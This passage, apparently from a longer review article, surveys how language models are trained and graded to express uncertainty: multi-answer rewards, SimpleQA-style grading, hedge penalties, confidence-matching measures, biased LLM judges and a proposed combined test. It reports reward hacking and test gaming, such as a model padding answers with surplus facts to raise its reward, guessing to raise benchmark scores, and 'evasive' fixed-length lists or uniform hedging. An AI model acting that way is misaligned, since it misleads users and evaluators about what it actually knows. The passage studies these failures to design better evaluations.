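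By their formula, training on such ratings raises each answer's original probability to a power greater than 1 and then rescales the results. If two equally good answers start at 0.6 and 0.4, a power of 2 changes them to 0.69 and 0.31, and a power of 5 to 0.88 and 0.12. The trained model therefore nearly always gives the most typical joke when asked for one, but when asked for a distribution of jokes it gives the most typical distribution, which is varied.

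In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time did, and diversity increased more for larger models. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each, such as "Name a US state". The models gave more of the right answers and still gave almost no wrong ones.

The probabilities are harder to use. The average probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet gave for US states were close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text. This is useful for producing realistic variety, but a patient needs to know how likely each disease is, not how often people write about it. One version of the prompt asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10, which would leave out the most likely diagnosis.

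Asking for probabilities may not be what produces the variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with simply asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o found 93% of the valid answers when asked only for the answers and 87% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model found 92% without probabilities and 94% with them.

### Learning how to list but not when

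Multi-Answer RL trains a model to give exactly K answers to every question. If K is 3, a model that assigns 99% probability to one answer must still add two more, and if five diagnoses are plausible, it must leave two out. Since every list in training has the same length, the model doesn't learn whether a shorter or longer one would have been better.

The same reward wouldn't work if the model could choose how many answers to give. Each extra answer can add a point and never loses one, so the longest list would always be best. The averaged Brier score also rewards padding, because adding a certainly wrong answer with a confidence of 0 to a single answer at 0.6 halves the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.12.

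A program could instead ask for three answers and show only those above a probability threshold, so a patient with one diagnosis at 0.99 would see only that one. This requires accurate probabilities for every answer, not just the first. The calibration error across all listed answers was 0.04 on DDXPlus, 0.21 on HotpotQA and 0.33 on MBPP, so a threshold would be reliable only on DDXPlus.

The other option is to include list length in the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) bases the reward on the position of the right diagnosis and the number of diagnoses listed, so a model can get a higher reward by listing four diagnoses instead of five. Saparina and Lapata's recall and precision rewards also let the length vary for ambiguous requests, since they penalize extra answers only when the request is clear.

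## Testing for real uncertainty and not evasion

A model may list several answers because it is unsure, or because it learned in training that lists rarely lose points. The replies can look the same, and most tests can't distinguish them. A test that accepts only a single right answer encourages guessing, and one that checks only whether the right answer appears somewhere in the reply encourages long lists.

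### Right-or-wrong grading

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep making confident errors partly because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, including MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than an answer containing errors.

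If two models have the same knowledge and only one admits when it is unsure, the one that always guesses will rank higher on the main benchmarks. Adding a few special tests for false answers would do little to change this, because developers would still compare their models on the main benchmarks.

Kalai and colleagues therefore want existing benchmarks to state a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This is Chow's rule with the threshold stated as well as the penalty. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2).

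If a benchmark doesn't state its confidence target, its makers have to agree on one penalty for wrong answers, and their choice may affect which model scores best. If the benchmark states the target, one model can score best at every target by answering only when its confidence is above it. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration, and a tester can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at several targets. Many models would probably do badly, since those that Mohamadi and colleagues tested mostly ignored the penalties in their instructions.

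The proposal has no score for a list of answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover every response, since a model can also show doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question. For the patient with a 0.6 chance of appendicitis and a 0.3 chance of a urinary stone, a target of 0.75 gives "appendicitis" an expected score of −0.6, so the model should say "I don't know". But naming both conditions would score better on average than "I don't know" if a correct pair earned more than a third of a point.

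### How factuality benchmarks grade hedges and lists

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions with one right answer each. A language model grades every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names both Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk is incorrect, even if it expresses doubt about van Dijk. It is less clear how the grader would treat "either Weghorst or van Dijk", which doesn't assert that van Dijk scored.

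Hedging a single answer does not change its grade. *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025) reprints the grading instructions, under which the right names of Barack Obama's daughters count as correct even from someone who is "not sure and would have to double check". Under the copy in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a wrong statement counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. A model can therefore hedge everything or nothing and get the same score. A true but incomplete answer counts as not attempted, as does "I don't know".

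SimpleQA's summary figure, an F-score, can also reward guessing. It equals twice the number of right answers divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number attempted. For a model with an F-score of 0.40, any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right raises the score on average. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers as an alternative, which could change the ranking of two models in their 2024 results. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong and declined the rest. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, but Claude would score higher if each wrong answer lost more than about 0.38 points.

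These grading rules are still in use. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), which tests how well models search the web for recent news, has nearly the same instructions. Other recent work treats alternatives differently. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) checks for replies that contradict themselves, such as one that identifies a person as fourth from the left and then concludes "the fifth". It exempts hedged alternatives, such as saying that an object is possibly late Shang but that early Western Zhou "cannot be ruled out". The grader in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ignores hedges and accepts any answer that covers the correct one. This is fairer to a reply that honestly lists several candidates, but any list could pass if it were long enough.

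### How a reward for coverage leads to padding

Multi-Answer RL fixes the number of answers. Otherwise, its reward would favor the longest list. If the model can choose the number, the reward must penalize extra answers, and a small penalty may not be enough.

In a clear case from *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent asks to do something, such as send a file to an outside address, and a program allows or blocks the request using fixed rules. A second model sees the decision and ten facts about the request, but not the rules. It has to name a set of facts, none of them unnecessary, that would force the same decision whatever the other facts were. It has 30 turns to try altered requests or check possible sets. A computer can work out every correct set in advance, so the grading contains no errors.

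The reward that Arunkumar and colleagues tried first gave up to 0.25 points for including the needed facts, 0.25 if the set was enough to force the decision, 0.15 for the share of cited facts that were relevant, and 0.20 if the set was exactly right. Another 0.15 was for finishing properly. The revised reward raised the part for an exact set to 0.50, cut most of the others and deducted 0.05 for each surplus fact. Suppose that two of the ten facts are needed. Leaving out the small charge for trying altered requests, the two formulas give:

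| Set of facts cited | First reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| The two needed facts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Those two and one more | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| All ten | 0.68 | −0.02 |
| Only one of the two | 0.43 | 0.35 |

Under the first reward, the exact set still scores highest, but a model that is uncertain which facts are needed does better to cite too many than too few. If a model is certain that one fact is needed but uncertain about a second, citing the second raises its expected reward when the chance that it is needed is above about 32%. Under the revised reward, the threshold is about 49%.

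The model learned to pad its answers with surplus facts. Within 25 training steps, the average number of surplus facts rose from 0.5 to 2.0 and the share of exactly right sets fell from 58% to 33%, yet the average reward rose by 0.012. Since the grading was perfect, the problem was in the reward weights.

The revised reward removed the reason to pad but didn't make the model better at the task. On new requests, the share of exact sets went from 53% to 56%, which could easily be chance. In a second run, from a separately trained copy, the share fell to 6%, with 3.5 surplus facts on average. These were only two runs of a small model, Qwen3-4B. Telling Claude Haiku 4.5, in one added sentence, to remove any fact the decision didn't depend on raised its share of exact sets from 58% to 75% without any training.

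The facts in these sets are parts of one explanation, whereas the diagnoses on a list are alternatives. But the incentive to add items is the same in both cases, because an extra item reduces the chance of leaving out the right one and carries little penalty.

### Why counting hedges can punish honest doubt

A model can also avoid errors by writing vaguely. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a model learns to write long captions for images, and a judging model checks its claims against each image. To discourage phrases such as "possibly a dog", the researchers multiply the reward by

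e^(−0.1 × excess hedges)

where each caption gets one free hedge for every 90 words. One excess hedge reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by 39%. With this penalty, the captions contained 0.89 hedges per 100 words instead of 1.75. The numbers of invented and missing details per caption hardly changed.

The program that counts hedges searches for certain words and phrases and has no access to the image. A 180-word caption of a blurred photograph is allowed two hedges without penalty, so an honest caption with seven would lose 39% of its reward. The list of phrases includes "about", which is often the accurate word for the size of a crowd, and the pattern "X or Y", which is how a caption would present two candidates. The judging model has better instructions: it should count a hedge as an error when the image clearly supports a definite claim and accept it when the image is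 ambiguous. Applying the penalty only in the clear cases would fix most of the problem, although the penalty would then depend on the judging model's accuracy.

Penalizing only false claims doesn't solve the problem either. When the judging model gave each caption a single overall score, captions became shorter and had fewer invented details, but they left out more of what was in the image.

### Comparing wording with confidence

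Yona, Aharoni and Geva's 2024 measure, which compares a claim's decisiveness with the model's confidence in it, penalizes both too much hedging and too little. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. To estimate confidence, Yona and colleagues asked the model the same question 20 more times and took the share of answers that didn't contradict the claim. The score for a reply is

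1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

over all the claims in it. Suppose a model's confidence that someone was born in 1958 is 0.6. A plain "1958", with a decisiveness of 1, scores 0.6, and "probably 1958", which readers might take as 0.7, scores 0.9. If the model's confidence is 0.95, the plain answer scores 0.95, and "it might be 1958", at 0.4, scores only 0.45.

A study that tested GPT and Gemini models in 2024 scored how well their hedging matched their confidence. It averaged the scores with equal weight for each level of confidence from 0 to 1, because otherwise a model that was rarely unsure would get a high score for never hedging. A model that states everything as certain gets 0.5 on this scale. Without special instructions, the models never hedged and scored 0.52 to 0.57. When told to express uncertainty, the best reached 0.70.

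Newer models haven't improved much. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) puts typical scores at 0.5 to 0.7. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) applies a variant of the measure to models that reason at length before answering. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.78 when confidence was estimated from token probabilities and 0.66 when it was estimated by resampling. Training models to reason didn't by itself improve the match between wording and confidence.

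A model can score well on this scale without matching its wording to its confidence. If it hedged every claim equally, with a decisiveness of 0.5, it would score 0.75, which is higher than any model in the 2024 tests. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes 0.5 as the score when decisiveness is unrelated to confidence, which is right for a model that always sounds certain but not for this one. A developer should therefore also check that decisiveness rises with confidence.

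Models might still use hedges in a consistent way of their own, for instance by always writing "perhaps" at a confidence of 0.8. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* The average confidence behind each hedge shifted from task to task, and different hedges had similar averages. For GPT-5, a hedge's average differed from the actual confidence by 0.11 on new questions from the same task and by 0.26 on other tasks. Most models ranked their expressions in a similar order across tasks, but largely because unhedged sentences reliably had the highest confidence. Without those sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader can therefore learn something about such a model's confidence from whether it hedges, but little from which hedge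 it uses.

Yona and colleagues (2024) leave out "either X or Y" answers, but their formula extends to them if we treat each candidate as a separate claim. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.6 for appendicitis and 0.3 for a stone. A list that states those probabilities scores 1, while "appendicitis or a stone" scores 0.85 if readers take it to mean 0.5 each.

The measure doesn't check whether the model is right, so a consistent error gets a perfect score if the model states it flatly. Yona, Geva and Matias accept this because they think matching words to confidence is achievable, while separating right answers from wrong ones may not be. They simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as a typical model's does. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its right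 answers. A hedge or a list would keep those answers available to the reader.

### Judges that mark down uncertainty

Language models do much of the grading in these tests, and the wording of an answer can affect the grade. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took answers that people had marked right or wrong, added phrases such as "I'm not sure" and had five models grade them against a reference answer. The table shows how often two of these models graded GPT-4's answers correctly.

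| Grader | Right answers, no hedge | Right answers, hedged | Wrong answers, no hedge | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |

The smaller grader rejected more than half of the right answers when they were hedged. It also rejected wrong answers much more often when they were hedged, which shows that it was reacting to the hedge and not to the answer. When the graders chose between two replies, hedging the stronger model's reply shifted more than 30% of their preferences to the weaker model's reply. Human graders didn't have this bias.

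These graders are from 2024, and larger ones were less affected, so current graders may do better. But the reward models in *One Bias After Another* (2026) still had a similar bias. A safe procedure is to remove the hedges before grading the content, then score the hedges separately against the model's confidence.

### A combined test

A developer can combine these checks in one test. It needs a few hundred questions with known answers, ranging from those the model nearly always gets right to those it rarely does. Ambiguous questions belong in a separate group, because even a model that knows every answer may have good reason to list several interpretations.

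For each question, the developer estimates the model's confidence by sampling single answers and checks the estimates against accuracy. The model then answers the same questions again, this time with any number of candidates.

Suppose two models have the same knowledge and each answers 100 questions. The table shows how often the right answer is among each model's one, two, three or four most likely candidates.

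| Confidence in the best answer | Questions | Top one | Top two | Top three | Top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (about 0.96) | 50 | 48 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Medium (about 0.60) | 30 | 18 | 27 | 28 | 29 |
| Low (about 0.30) | 20 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 15 |

The candid model gives one answer when its confidence is high, two when it is medium and four when it is low. The evasive model always gives three. Their coverage is the same, since 48 + 27 + 15 and 49 + 28 + 13 both equal 90, but the other measures distinguish the two models. In the table below, a candidate is plausible if it makes up at least 5% of the model's single answers. The payoff is 1 point for a list that contains the right answer and -1 for a list that doesn't, and each candidate after the first subtracts 0.1.

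| Measure | Candid model | Evasive model | Always committing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 90% | 72% |
| Average number of candidates | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Commits when confidence is high | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Candidates at high, medium and low confidence | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Plausible candidates | 100% | 57% | 100% |
| Average payoff | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

On the 50 questions where its confidence was high, the evasive model added 100 candidates and gained one right answer. On the hardest questions it listed too few and missed two right answers that the candid model included. Its payoff equals that of a rule that always lists three candidates, so choosing how many to list did not improve its payoff. If checking a candidate took the reader no effort, the two models would have the same payoff, and only the other measures would distinguish them.

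The developer can also randomly shuffle the candid model's list lengths among the questions. The average length stays at 1.9, but coverage falls from 90% to about 80%, because some hard questions now get one answer and some easy ones get four. The same shuffle does not change the evasive model's coverage.

The developer should check candidates for duplicates as well as plausibility, since two wordings of the same diagnosis count as one candidate. The developer should also grade a generic reply, such as "a medical condition", for every question. If the grader accepts it, the reply gets 100% coverage, and the test can't detect evasive vagueness until the developer makes the grader stricter. The penalty for errors should be checked too, since Ellinger and Groh's trained models lost their advantage on questions about places when the scoring stopped penalizing wrong answers.

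Comparing two training methods by their coverage at a single list length can mislead, because a method that only makes lists longer will also raise coverage. Yona, Geva and Matias recommend comparing error-reduction methods across a whole range of error rates. The equivalent for lists is to compare coverage at several average lengths.

They also warn that a model may learn the style of uncertainty from surface clues, for example by hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Such a model could pass much of the combined test, because rare names and low confidence usually go together. To catch it, the developer can ask about pairs of equally obscure people, where the model consistently gives the correct birthplace for one person but doesn't know the other's. A model that responds to its own uncertainty should commit to one answer for the first person and list candidates or abstain for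 the second.
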